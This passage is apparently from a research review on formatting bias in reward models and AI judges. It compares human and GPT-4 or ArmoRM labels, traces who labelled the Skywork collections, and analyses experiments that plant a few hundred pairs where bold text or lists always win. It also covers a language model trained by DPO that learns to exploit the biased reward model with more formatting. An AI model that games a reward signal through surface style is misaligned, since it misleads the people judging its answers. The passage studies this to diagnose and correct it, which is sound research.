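Some of the raters also explained their choices. One chose an itinerary for a cycling trip because the list format made the route easier to read and understand. Another praised an answer as the most structured, and pointed out that the task was to outline a plot. People aren't always right about why they chose something, but these two noticed the layout and considered it an advantage. Both tasks suit a list, though, so their comments don't show that they prefer lists on other prompts.

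## Formatting preferences in AI-generated labels

AI models, rather than people, labeled many of the preference pairs used to train reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced more than half of the labels in Preference 700K, a widely used collection of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. If AI raters favor formatting more than people do, a reward model could learn a strong formatting bias from its labels even though people's preference is mild.

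The most direct way to get AI labels is to show a language model a prompt and two answers and ask which is better, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists the method's advantages as scalability and the written explanations a judge can give. Some developers instead have the language model score each answer on several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, then mark the answer with the higher average score as preferred. Others use an existing reward model to rank a batch of answers, then train the next reward model on those rankings.

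### GPT-4 on matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the same matched pairs they used for reward models, 200 per format. GPT-4 Turbo often rated the two answers as tied, whereas a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score.

| Format | Chose the formatted answer | Tie | Chose the plain answer | Win rate, counting a tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 160 | 38 | 2 | 89.5% |
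| List | 89 | 106 | 5 | 75.75% |
| Emoji | 147 | 53 | 0 | 86.75% |
| Link | 149 | 51 | 0 | 87.25% |

The counts for lists give 71%, not the published 75.75%, so one of the two must be wrong. Either way, the win rate understates how strong the preference for lists would be in training data. Under the usual loss, a tie provides no training signal, and a developer would probably drop it. The list would then win 89 of the remaining 94 pairs, or 95%, and the emoji and the link would win all of theirs.

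Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers gave the correct length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 ranked the slightly more rigorous one higher. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 ranked that one higher instead. They chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

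OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so these results are weak evidence about the judges developers use now. But GPT-4's labels are still in use because developers keep reusing old preference datasets.

### GPT-4's labels compared with people's

Zhang and colleagues counted formats in winning and losing answers, using human votes from the arena and two datasets that GPT-4 labelled, UltraFeedback and the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval. They conclude that GPT-4 usually favors bold text and lists more than people do, and that only GPT-4 favors emojis and links.

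| Dataset | Rater | Answers with links (winners / losers) | Answers with exclamation marks (winners / losers) | Average words (winners / losers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS Arena | People | 1.20% / 1.08% | 18.5% / 15.8% | 192 / 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 1.58% / 1.32% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.17% / 2.32% | 22.5% / 24.0% | 198 / 175 |

The figures for links are weak evidence that people and GPT-4 differ. If no pair had links in both answers, the answer with a link won 54.5% of the time in AlpacaEval and 52.6% in the arena. The arena had only about 1,100 such pairs, so the human figure could easily be as high as GPT-4's. For exclamation marks, the gap is larger for people than for GPT-4. The matched pairs are much better evidence of GPT-4's preference for links, but Zhang and colleagues didn't show those pairs to people.

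The datasets also have different prompts and answers. AlpacaEval is especially hard to compare because GPT-4 wrote one answer in every pair and also judged them. Whenever GPT-4's own answer won, its formatting counted as a feature of winning answers. That answer may have won because it was better, or because GPT-4 favours text that resembles its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested for this favouritism in 2023 but had too little data to reach a conclusion.

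A controlled comparison requires people and AI raters to judge the same pairs, preferably pairs that differ only in formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for structure, using both human and language-model judges. Without such data, a reward model's strong bias toward links might suggest that GPT-4's labels caused it, but we can't rule out the human labels as the cause.

### Whether separate scores reduce the preference

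UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and answers with higher average scores were treated as preferred. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback than in their other datasets, and suggest this is because the scored qualities have less to do with formatting than a general judgement does.

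The suggestion is plausible, but averaging helps only if formatting affects some scores but not others. Suppose bold text adds one point to an answer's helpfulness score and nothing to the other three. The average rises by 0.25, which is too little to outweigh a large difference in quality. But it still decides every pair that would otherwise be tied, because the label records only which average was higher. If bold text adds a point to all four scores, because a tidy answer looks more truthful and honest as well as more helpful, the average rises by a full point, and scoring the qualities separately doesn't reduce the bias.

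Zhang and colleagues' results count against the stronger version of their hypothesis. Links have a bigger gap in UltraFeedback than in either of the other datasets in the table. More importantly, a reward model they trained on UltraFeedback with all formatted answers left in chose the bold answer in 89% of matched pairs and the list in 92.5%. They had kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point, so near-ties decided by a little formatting can't be the main explanation. The pretrained model can't be the whole explanation for bold either, since the same model chose the bold answer only 57.5% of the time when the training data had no bold text.

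Formatting may have raised several of GPT-4's scores at once, or the better answers may have had more formatting. The second explanation is quite likely in a dataset where four models of different ability answer each prompt. Testing the hypothesis properly would require labeling the same UltraFeedback pairs twice with GPT-4, once with separate scores and once with a single overall choice, and training a reward model on each set of labels.

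Zhang and colleagues offer two existing models as further support, but neither helps much. Zephyr is a chatbot trained directly on UltraFeedback pairs, and they inferred its preferences from how training changed the probability of each answer. They describe its 72% preference for exclamation marks as consistent with the dataset, but exclamation marks were more common in UltraFeedback's losing answers. They also give two conflicting figures for Zephyr's preference for lists, 50% and 82%.

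The other model, ArmoRM, is a reward model that scores several qualities separately and then combines the scores. It chose the answer with a list in 50.5% of pairs, which is close to chance, and the answer without the link in 73%. But it chose the bold answer in 98%. Separate scores may protect against some formatting biases, but not all.

### Who labelled the Skywork collection

ArmoRM's bias toward bold text also matters for other reward models, because developers have used ArmoRM to rate responses. Skywork AI released the Skywork Reward Preference 80K collection in 2024. It contains 81,973 pairs, and many later reward models were trained on it. The shares below are calculated from the counts Liu and colleagues give for each component.

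| Component | Pairs | Share | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Listed as people |

An AI rater or a reward model therefore supplied 83% of the labels. Human preferences shaped only part of the remaining 17%, which includes WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels each prompt as harmful or harmless and each answer as a refusal or not. Liu and colleagues turned these labels into preference pairs by ranking the refusal higher if the prompt was harmful and lower if it was harmless, so nobody had to compare the two answers for overall quality. They then kept only the pairs that an early version of their reward model already ranked correctly. HelpSteer2, in which people rated each answer for helpfulness and other qualities, is the only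 component where a person's liking for lists could have directly influenced the label.

A corrected version of the collection, v0.2, left out about 5,000 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a test set. ArmoRM still labelled roughly 70% of what remained. A finding that formatted answers win in this collection therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's labels and can't be read as a human preference. Liu and colleagues used v0.2 in *BiasReducer* to learn how to edit reward models.

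The way the Magpie pairs were built could make ArmoRM's preferences unusually visible. For each prompt, one Llama model wrote five answers, and the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected answers. If the five were equally good, each had an even chance of containing bold text, and ArmoRM always scored bold higher, two answers picked at random would differ in whether they used bold half the time. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers would differ unless all five were alike, which happens once in 16 cases, so 94% of the pairs would train the next reward model to score bold higher. Real answers also differ in quality, which would weaken the effect.

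A later step may have had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues selected pairs with a high average ArmoRM score across the two answers. A pair with bold text in both answers would do well by that measure, but a reward model would learn nothing about bold from it. Half of the selected Magpie pairs are also maths problems, where correctness probably accounts for more of the score. It would take a count to establish how many of the pairs differ in bold.

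Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, so they subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the weaker models' datasets. This changed which pairs entered the collection, but it couldn't change which answer won within a pair, because both answers came from the same model and their scores dropped by the same amount.

### The curation behind Skywork-Reward-V2

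For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used far more data than the earlier Skywork models had and combined human and AI labels more carefully. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and trained on 26 million. They started from the earlier Skywork collection and also drew on Preference 700K, so some pairs that ArmoRM and GPT-4 had labelled entered the new process.

In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs using a guideline that a language model had written for each pair. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Several language models then labelled more pairs, each time after reading similar pairs that people had already judged. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human labels, and used its mistakes to choose which kinds of pair to label next. Eight rounds produced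 about one million pairs.

The second stage had no human annotators. Liu and colleagues left a pair unchanged if its existing label matched the preference of the best reward model so far, and otherwise used the language models to decide. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. Every pair with an original human label had gone to the first stage, so around 96% of the final training data had no direct human judgement.

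A rule that keeps labels when a reward model agrees with them can strengthen a preference that the labels and the model share. Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good and only one has bold text. The old labels favour the bold answer 60% of the time, the reward model favours it 88% of the time, and their choices are otherwise independent. They agree on the bold answer in 52.8% of pairs and on the plain one in 4.8%, so the bold answer wins 92% of the pairs where they agree. Even if the language models ignored formatting when settling the disagreements, the bold answer would win 74% of all pairs, up from 60%.

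Skywork's 2025 reward models relied on style less than their 2024 predecessors. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. The 2024 model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the correct answer in 74.2% of pairs when the styles matched and 49.3% when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The 2025 model built on the same pretrained model scored 95.0% and 86.5%. Some of this improvement surely comes from the newer model being better at recognising correct answers, so the scores don't show that the new labels favour formatting less.

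Human work seems to have been important for quality in general. In a small-scale version of the first stage, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking produced most of the gain. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for labels from people with the guidelines and tools. None of these tests isolated formatting, so they don't show whether guidelines and a search engine also make people less likely to favor neatly formatted lists.

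### More recent AI judges

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the JudgeBiasBench benchmark to measure formatting bias in newer AI judges. They took answer pairs with human labels and had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove attractive formatting from the better answer and add it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each rewritten pair, and they kept the 304 of 500 pairs on which it still agreed with the human label. They report the share of a judge's originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting.

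This flip rate was 41.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for o4-mini and 12.2% for Kimi K2, each with a margin of error of roughly four to seven points. Language models trained specifically as judges did worse, at 36% to 62%. The 2024 Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 46.8%, compared with 20.4% for its 2025 successor, a drop that fits the improvement on RM-Bench.

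These numbers can't be compared with GPT-4 Turbo's win rates, because a slight preference for bold can decide a matched pair, while in JudgeBiasBench formatting has to outweigh a difference in quality. A judge that recognised quality well and used formatting only to break ties could choose the bold answer in every matched pair and still have a low flip rate.

The benchmark may also make AI judges look less susceptible than they are. It excludes any rewritten pair on which formatting misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is missing some of the cases most likely to mislead similar judges. On the other hand, not every flip in a judge's verdict is due to the intended change. Across all twelve biases, Claude switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, which suggests a good deal of plain inconsistency. Zhou and colleagues don't separate the two directions for formatting.

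Even so, formatting was Claude's largest weakness of the twelve, although Claude had the highest accuracy of any judge on the original versions of these pairs. Zhou and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with making judges more robust in general. The formatting results don't clearly support this, since Kimi K2, which they don't count as a reasoning model, had the lowest rate. The newest judges in the study date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the stronger models now available as raters. The people who labelled the original pairs never saw the rewritten ones, and some of them might have chosen differently too.

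Liu and colleagues' *BiasReducer* compares reward models with people on the same answers, using arena votes in which people chose the less stylish answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model matched the voters' choice on only 22.9% of these pairs. A reward model like this would be a poor substitute for those voters. But the test leaves out every pair in which people chose the more stylish answer, so it can't show how much reward models and people differ overall.

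### Whose bias an AI rater passes on

When a reward model is trained on ArmoRM's labels, ArmoRM is the rater, so its preference for bold text is part of the rater data. It is still unclear where ArmoRM's preference came from. It may come from ArmoRM's own training pairs, many of which were labeled by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or it may have arisen from how ArmoRM generalized during training.

Comparing ArmoRM with a related model, FsfairX, suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues describe both as trained on Preference 700K, with ArmoRM adding the separate quality scores. On Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, both strongly favoured bold (98% for ArmoRM and 95.5% for FsfairX). But ArmoRM chose the emoji version in 55% of pairs and FsfairX in 15%, while for links the figures were 27% and 64.5%. The shared training data can't explain these differences, which must come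 from the way ArmoRM was extended, including any extra ratings used to train its quality scores.

The right repair depends on where ArmoRM's preference for bold came from. If ArmoRM learned it from GPT-4's labels, retraining on better labels should reduce the preference in ArmoRM and in every reward model that learns from ArmoRM. If the preference originated in ArmoRM, better labels would do little, and a developer would need to change how ArmoRM is trained or stop using it as a rater. Replacing it with another reward model trained in the same way might bring the preference back.

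To judge whether a reward model trained on the Skywork collection exaggerates the formatting preferences in its data, a researcher would have to compare the model with ArmoRM and the collection's other raters rather than with people.

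## Experiments that add or remove formatted preference pairs

Surveys of existing preference data can't show what a reward model would have learned from different data, so researchers have to change the data and retrain. They can delete the pairs that contain formatting, or add pairs in which the formatted answer always wins, and then measure the new reward model's win rate on matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues did both with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer.

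Deleting the formatted pairs from the training data lowered the win rates for bold text and lists from about 90% to about 50%, and adding a few hundred pairs created a strong preference again. So training data can create a formatting bias, although neither change shows whether raters liked the formatting itself or whether formatting was correlated with other qualities they preferred in the response pool.

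### Planting pairs in which formatting always wins

Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback answers whose average scores differed by more than 1.0. They deleted every pair in which either answer contained the format they were studying, so the remaining labels provided no direct evidence about it.

They then made new pairs the same way they had made their matched test pairs, by removing the bold text or list from a language model's answer to get a plain version. In each of these planted pairs, they labelled the formatted version as the better answer.

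Zhang and colleagues started every reward model from Llama-3-8B-it, the eight-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. They trained each one for a single pass through the mixture of ordinary and planted pairs, in batches of 128, then tested it on 200 matched pairs per format.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Approximate number | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
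| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | Not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list together | 500 and 1,000 | 83.0% | 80.0% |

In the rows for a single dose, the two columns come from different reward models, one trained with planted bold pairs and the other with planted list pairs.

The numbers of pairs in the table are inferred, because Zhang and colleagues give only percentages, and two versions of their paper differ on what 71,600 refers to. In the preprint, it is the number of pairs left after the deletion. In the version published in 2025, it is the number left after the score threshold alone. The percentages were probably calculated from 71,600 either way, since 0.14%, 0.35%, 0.70% and 1.40% of it come to almost exactly 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. But if the deletion came afterwards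 and removed 57% of the pairs, as it did in a separate test, only about 30,800 ordinary pairs were left. The 500 planted pairs, though still very few, would then be 1.6% of the training data, and the paper's claim that less than 1% is enough would hold only for the smaller doses.

With 200 test pairs, each win rate has a standard error of roughly three points, so some of the changes in the table are too small to distinguish from chance. The first 100 list pairs raised the win rate by 20.5 points, far more than chance would explain, and the next 900 raised it by only 8 more. For bold, the first 100 pairs had no clear effect, and most of the increase came between 250 and 500 pairs.

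The two formats may behave differently because bold always looks the same in the text, while lists can be numbered or bulleted, short or long, so a reward model might learn a more uniform response to bold once it learns one. Zhang and colleagues observed that bold tends to dominate when they plant both formats in equal amounts, which is why they used twice as many list pairs in the last row. This explanation is tentative because there is only one figure for each dose, and the jump for bold might come earlier or later if the same pairs arrived in a different order.

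The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network, could also matter. The two versions of the paper report identical win rates but different learning rates, 0.000005 in one and 0.000001 in the other. Since a reward model trains on each planted pair only once, a fivefold difference could easily change how many pairs are needed, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both rates.

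### Why a few hundred pairs are enough

The planted pairs' share of the whole dataset is a misleading measure of the dose, because after the deletion they are the only pairs that contain bold text. If there are 500 of them, bold wins all 500 comparisons. The other 71,000 pairs are about accuracy, tone, length and much else, and they provide almost no evidence for or against bold.

The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. As in the two-generator example, the best weight w for bold depends on how often bold wins. If bold won 95% of the planted pairs, and the two answers in each were otherwise equal, the best weight would be

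w = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

and this would be true for 100 planted pairs or 10,000, in a dataset of any size. When bold wins all of them there is no best weight, because every increase in w lowers the loss a little further. Only the end of training stops it from growing.

The number of planted pairs still matters, because it limits how far the weight can move in one pass. But planted pairs move it efficiently. Let d be the chosen answer's current lead over the rejected one. The slope of the loss for that pair is

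dL/dd = −(1 − σ(d))

and the size of the slope determines how hard the pair pushes on the network. Two versions of the same answer start with nearly equal scores, so d is close to zero and the push is about 0.5. For an ordinary pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by two points, the push is 0.12. As training goes on and the reward model gets better at ordinary pairs, most of them push less and less, while a planted pair keeps pushing at nearly full strength until formatting alone gives a sizeable lead.

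A planted pair also concentrates its adjustment on formatting, because formatting is the only reason the two answers' hidden states differ. In an ordinary pair, the adjustment spreads across everything in the hidden state that differs between the answers. With 71,600 ordinary pairs and 500 planted ones, training takes about 560 steps. Most of those steps include a planted pair, and each planted pair moves the score for bold in the same direction. Ordinary pairs could work against this indirectly, for instance if the network represents bold text much as it represents shouting, but none of them contains a losing answer in bold.

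The test is also very sensitive, because a win rate ignores the size of each difference. Suppose bold raises an answer's score by 0.12 points on average, and the effect is normally distributed across answers with a standard deviation of 0.1. Bold would then win about 88% of matched pairs, the figure that Zhang and colleagues found with 500 planted pairs. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that leads by 0.12 points has only a 53% chance of being preferred, so the effect would be too small to matter in most comparisons between answers of different quality. The real effect may be much larger, but we can't tell from the win rate alone.

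The planted doses are roughly similar to what UltraFeedback contains naturally, at least for bold. In the binarised version, which has one pair per prompt, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 3.15% of winning answers and 2.62% of losing ones, a difference of 0.53 points. In the preprint's count of 340,025 UltraFeedback pairs, which takes several pairs from each prompt, the difference was 1.25 points. Ordinary data therefore has a net surplus of roughly 0.5% to 1.3% of pairs favouring bold, and a planted surplus of 0.70% produced almost the same win rate as ordinary data (88% against 89%).

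The match may be partly a coincidence, because neither count used exactly the pairs in the training experiment. The natural pairs also differ from the planted ones in that bold answers lose many of them. Assuming no pair had bold in both answers, bold answers won only 55% of discordant pairs by the first count and 62% by the second. The natural surplus is much larger for lists, at about 7% to 11% of pairs, and the win rate after training on those pairs is also much higher, at 92.5%. Even 1,000 planted list pairs that never conflicted produced a win rate of only 79.5%.

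### From matched pairs to ordinary answers

Zhang and colleagues made the planted pairs and the test pairs in the same way, so a high win rate might reflect an artifact of that method. For example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to the slightly awkward prose that remains when someone removes a list. The test would count this as a preference for lists, but it would not affect the score of an answer that a language model originally wrote as prose.

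They have some evidence from natural answers. Llama-3-8B-it wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. With the reward model that had both kinds of planted pair, the share of selected answers containing bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The planted preference therefore seems to extend beyond the test pairs. But the shares also rose with the reward model that had no planted pairs, though usually by less. That model may have had some formatting bias left, or Llama's better answers may have had more lists and bold text. The effect of planting is the difference between the two models' increases, which for bold is less than nine points.

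Zhang and colleagues also used the reward model with both planted preferences to train a language model. Before training, 0.4% of the language model's answers contained bold text and 27% contained lists. In each of three rounds, it wrote five answers per prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the direct preference optimisation (DPO) algorithm made the better ones more likely. Afterwards, 26.9% of the answers contained bold text and 55.6% contained lists. When the researchers did the same amount of scoring in a single round, the figures were 4.2% and 44.8%, so repeated rounds let the language model exploit the reward model more.

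Not all of the increase can be attributed to the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues compare their result with an existing language model that started from the same point and went through a similar procedure, but used a reward model trained on a larger set of ordinary preference data. Without any planted pairs, that model used lists in 48.7% of its answers and bold in 41.5%, a higher rate of bold than the planted pairs produced.

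### Removing formatted pairs

For the deletion test, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on all 71,600 pairs and a second after deleting every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list. They trained a third on all the pairs with a changed training objective. This method, Format Decoupling, builds the reward from two outputs of the network instead of one and penalises correlation between the score and the formatting.

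| Training | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists | Accuracy in four RewardBench categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, usual loss | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3%, 71.4%, 83.1%, 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted, usual loss | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2%, 64.4%, 75.5%, 81.4% |
| All pairs, Format Decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2%, 72.8%, 82.9%, 89.7% |

RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Zhang and colleagues used a filtered version of RewardBench.

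Deleting the formatted pairs removed nearly all of the measured bias. Both reward models trained with the usual loss started from the same pretrained model, so a bias that came entirely from that model would have survived the deletion. The bias therefore depended on something about the formatted pairs, whether GPT-4's preference for formatting or a correlation in the response pool.

Filtering removed 57% of the training data, mostly because of lists. They appear in about 35% of winning answers and 28% of losing ones in the binarised dataset, so if the two were independent, 53% of pairs would have a list in at least one answer. Those pairs also contained a lot of information unrelated to lists, and accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points in the four RewardBench categories.

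The accuracy lost after deletion probably came from having fewer pairs, or less varied ones, rather than from removing the formatting bias. Removing the bias could lower accuracy if the better answers in RewardBench tend to have more formatting, because a biased reward model would get some of them right based on formatting alone. But Format Decoupling brought the win rates just as close to 50% without losing much accuracy in any category, and it raised accuracy in one by 4.6 points. Training on a random 43% of the original data would help show whether the loss came from having fewer pairs or less varied ones.

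Format Decoupling also makes it harder to blame the data alone, because it used the same answers and labels as the first row of the table and removed the preference by changing the objective. This doesn't show that the usual objective is the source either, since Format Decoupling would remove a preference that GPT-4 really had as readily as one that the reward model had added. The bias appeared only with both the formatted pairs and an objective that let the score depend on formatting.

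### Whether a preference for bold survives deletion

In the planted-pair experiment, the reward model trained without planted pairs still chose the bold answer in 57.5% of matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant bias and conclude that removing all examples of a format doesn't completely remove the preference for it. If they are right, the remaining preference probably comes from the pretrained model.

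The statistical evidence is weak. A win rate of 57.5% is 115 wins out of 200, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. A reward model with no preference would land at least that far from 50% in about one test out of 25. That passes the usual threshold for significance, but the researchers measured four win rates after deleting formatted pairs (57.5% and 51.0% in one experiment, 49.0% and 52.5% in the other). If all four true rates were 50%, there would be about a 15% chance of at least one result this extreme.

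The other experiment also had a different result for bold, a win rate of 49.0%, with the same pretrained model and what appears to be much the same deletion. Together the two experiments have 213 wins out of 400, or 53.3%, which is well within the range of chance if they used different test pairs. If they used the same 200 pairs, the choice of pairs can't explain why bold won 17 more times in one experiment than in the other. The difference would have to come from the training runs, such as a different learning rate, a slightly different deletion rule or a different order of pairs. In that case, the residual preference for bold would depend on such details and would not be much of a fixed property of the pretrained model.

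Llama 3 may have a weak bias toward bold text, since the 57.5% result alone is compatible with a true win rate from about 51% to 64%. A test with 2,000 pairs and several training runs would settle the matter. Most of the compute would go to training the reward models, and scoring the extra pairs would add little. The existing results do rule out a win rate close to the original 89% once the formatted pairs are removed.

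### Debiased data that ignored formatting

Removing other biases from the data doesn't necessarily reduce formatting bias. Developers made the reward model OffsetBias by further training FsfairX on data meant to correct several known biases, including a preference for long answers, but they did not address formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on their matched pairs.

The win rate for lists rose from 68.5% in FsfairX to 84% in OffsetBias. The increase is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which pairs were tested. Over the same training, the win rate for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. The win rate for emojis rose from 15% to 28%, so the preference for plain text over emojis weakened. The win rate for links hardly changed.

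The corrective data must have contained some signal about lists, or else changed something in the network that lists depend on. Its better answers may have had more lists than its deliberately flawed ones, which is a response-pool correlation that any new dataset can introduce by accident. Counting the lists in each group would be an easy way to check. Bold text may have been more evenly divided between the groups, or more common in the flawed answers. Alternatively, reducing the weight on length may have left the reward model more dependent on other visible clues, including lists. The win rates don't show which explanation is correct. The first effect would come entirely from the data, while the second would come more from learning than from the labels.

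If the better answers in the OffsetBias data do contain more lists, reward models trained on the Skywork collection, which includes OffsetBias pairs, were also trained on pairs that favor lists.

### A later paper that repeats the original figures

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, appear at first to have repeated the planted-pair experiment. Their method, DIR, trains a small extra network to guess from the reward model's hidden states which answer in a pair has the unwanted feature, and adjusts the reward model to make this harder. For the formatting test, they describe a training set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with planted pairs added, 0.7% for bold and 1.4% for lists. They report that a reward model with the usual loss then chose bold in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%.

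These are the figures that Zhang and colleagues reported for UltraFeedback with nothing planted in it. Li and colleagues compare DIR with three other training methods on six measures, and all 18 figures for those methods are identical to those in the earlier paper. Yet Li and colleagues say they trained all their reward models from Llama 3.1, while Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3. Retraining from a different pretrained model on different data would not reproduce 18 results to the last decimal place, so Li and colleagues almost certainly copied the comparison figures rather than rerunning the experiments.

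The DIR paper therefore doesn't count as a second demonstration that a few planted pairs create a formatting bias. Only its results for DIR are new, with win rates of 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists. These suggest that the method works, but without a reward model trained from Llama 3.1 on the same data with the usual loss, we can't tell how much bias there was to remove. The lack of this baseline also weakens the claim that DIR improves accuracy. DIR scored 80.1% in the second RewardBench category, compared with 72.8% for Format Decoupling, but some or all of that gap could be due to DIR's newer pretrained model.

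### What happens when the labels conflict

Real raters never favour formatting as consistently as the planted labels do. In the human-labelled datasets, the more structured answer won 62% to 75% of the pairs that differed in structure, and those answers also differed in content. A reward model trained on such labels therefore gets conflicting evidence about formatting, and the differences in content could also explain why an answer won. Results from pairs in which formatting always wins and nothing else differs show how little evidence can be enough to produce a bias in the most favourable case, but they can't predict how strong a bias 500 ordinary pairs would produce.

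Zhang and colleagues report no control in which the planted labels were random or reversed. With random labels, the formatted version would win half of the planted pairs. If the win rate for bold still rose, then merely encountering bold text during training would be enough to bring out a preference for it, regardless of the labels. With reversed labels, the plain version would always win. If Llama 3 had no initial bias for or against bold, 500 reversed pairs should lower the win rate for bold to about 12%, the mirror image of 88%. A much smaller fall would suggest that the pretrained model learns a preference for bold more readily than a preference against it.

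The closest experiment to these controls is a separate one by Li and colleagues on flattery. They took HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, and added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in some of the pairs. They varied the share of pairs they altered and how often the phrase went into the chosen answer. They then measured how often each resulting reward model picked the better answer, first on unaltered pairs and then on pairs in which the worse answer began with the phrase. The table gives the change in accuracy between these two tests for models trained with the usual loss, calculated from their results.

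| Share of training pairs altered | Phrase in the chosen answer 30% of the time | 50% of the time | 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 points | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 40% | +2.9 points | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 points | −1.0 | −6.7 |

When the phrase usually appeared in rejected answers, the reward model learned to score answers containing it lower, so adding it to the worse answer made the better one easier to pick. When the phrase usually appeared in chosen answers, the same addition led the reward model to make more mistakes. When it was split evenly, accuracy dropped only slightly. The direction of the labels therefore largely determined what the reward model learned, and exposure to the phrase alone had little effect. The small drop occurred at all three doses, which might indicate a slight initial bias toward agreement, but differences of a point or two are probably noise.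 At the 40% dose, the even split reduced accuracy slightly more than the 70% split.

The effects are also modest compared with those of Zhang and colleagues' planted pairs, even though Li and colleagues altered up to 80% of the data. If the phrase had no other connection with quality, the 70% split would justify a weight of at most ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. Adding 0.85 points to the worse answer reverses a choice only when the better answer was ahead by less than that. The same preference would look much larger on matched pairs.

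The result for a flattering phrase may not carry over exactly to lists. People write lists for good reasons, and a pretrained model has seen an enormous number of them in all kinds of text, so it could have stronger associations with lists than with one stock phrase. A researcher could easily repeat the experiment with formatting by taking the existing UltraFeedback planted pairs and letting the formatted answer win 30%, 50% or 70% of the time.

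Research on other kinds of training gives another reason for caution about small doses. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared datasets with a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained language models without a separate reward model, on artificial tasks in mathematics, following instructions and answering questions about documents. More misleading examples often, but not always, made the models worse. Two preference-learning methods, including DPO, were relatively robust in mathematics, while ordinary training on example answers was more robust on tasks with long, complicated contexts.

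DPO could tolerate large amounts of misleading data, while 100 planted pairs were enough to shift a reward model's preference for lists. This difference is somewhat surprising because both methods use the same logistic loss on preference pairs. The results are compatible, though, because Shuieh and colleagues measured task performance, and a language model can acquire a preference for an irrelevant feature and still answer correctly if the evidence for the right answer is strong enough.

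## Whether reward models exaggerate the preferences in their data

A few hundred planted pairs can give a reward model a preference for formatting, but this doesn't show whether the preference is stronger than the one in its labels. If training strengthens the preferences in the data, even a mild and sensible liking for lists would become a strong bias, and better raters would only partly solve the problem. Amplification means that a reward model prefers formatting more strongly than its raters do, measured on the same pairs and the same scale, but most published comparisons use the wrong scale.

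### Why a higher win rate is not enough

Suppose that raters judge pairs whose answers are equal except for formatting, and choose the formatted answer 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that learned this preference perfectly would give the formatted answer a lead of

ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points

because σ(0.64) is about 0.655. It would give the same lead in every pair, so the formatted answer would score higher in 100% of them. The reward model's win rate would be far above the raters' 65.5%, but it would have exaggerated nothing. Its scores would predict the raters' choices exactly.

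The gap arises because raters' choices vary from one judgement to the next, while a reward model always ranks the same two answers in the same order. Taking a majority vote removes some of the raters' variation too. If three raters judge each pair independently, most of them choose the formatted answer with probability

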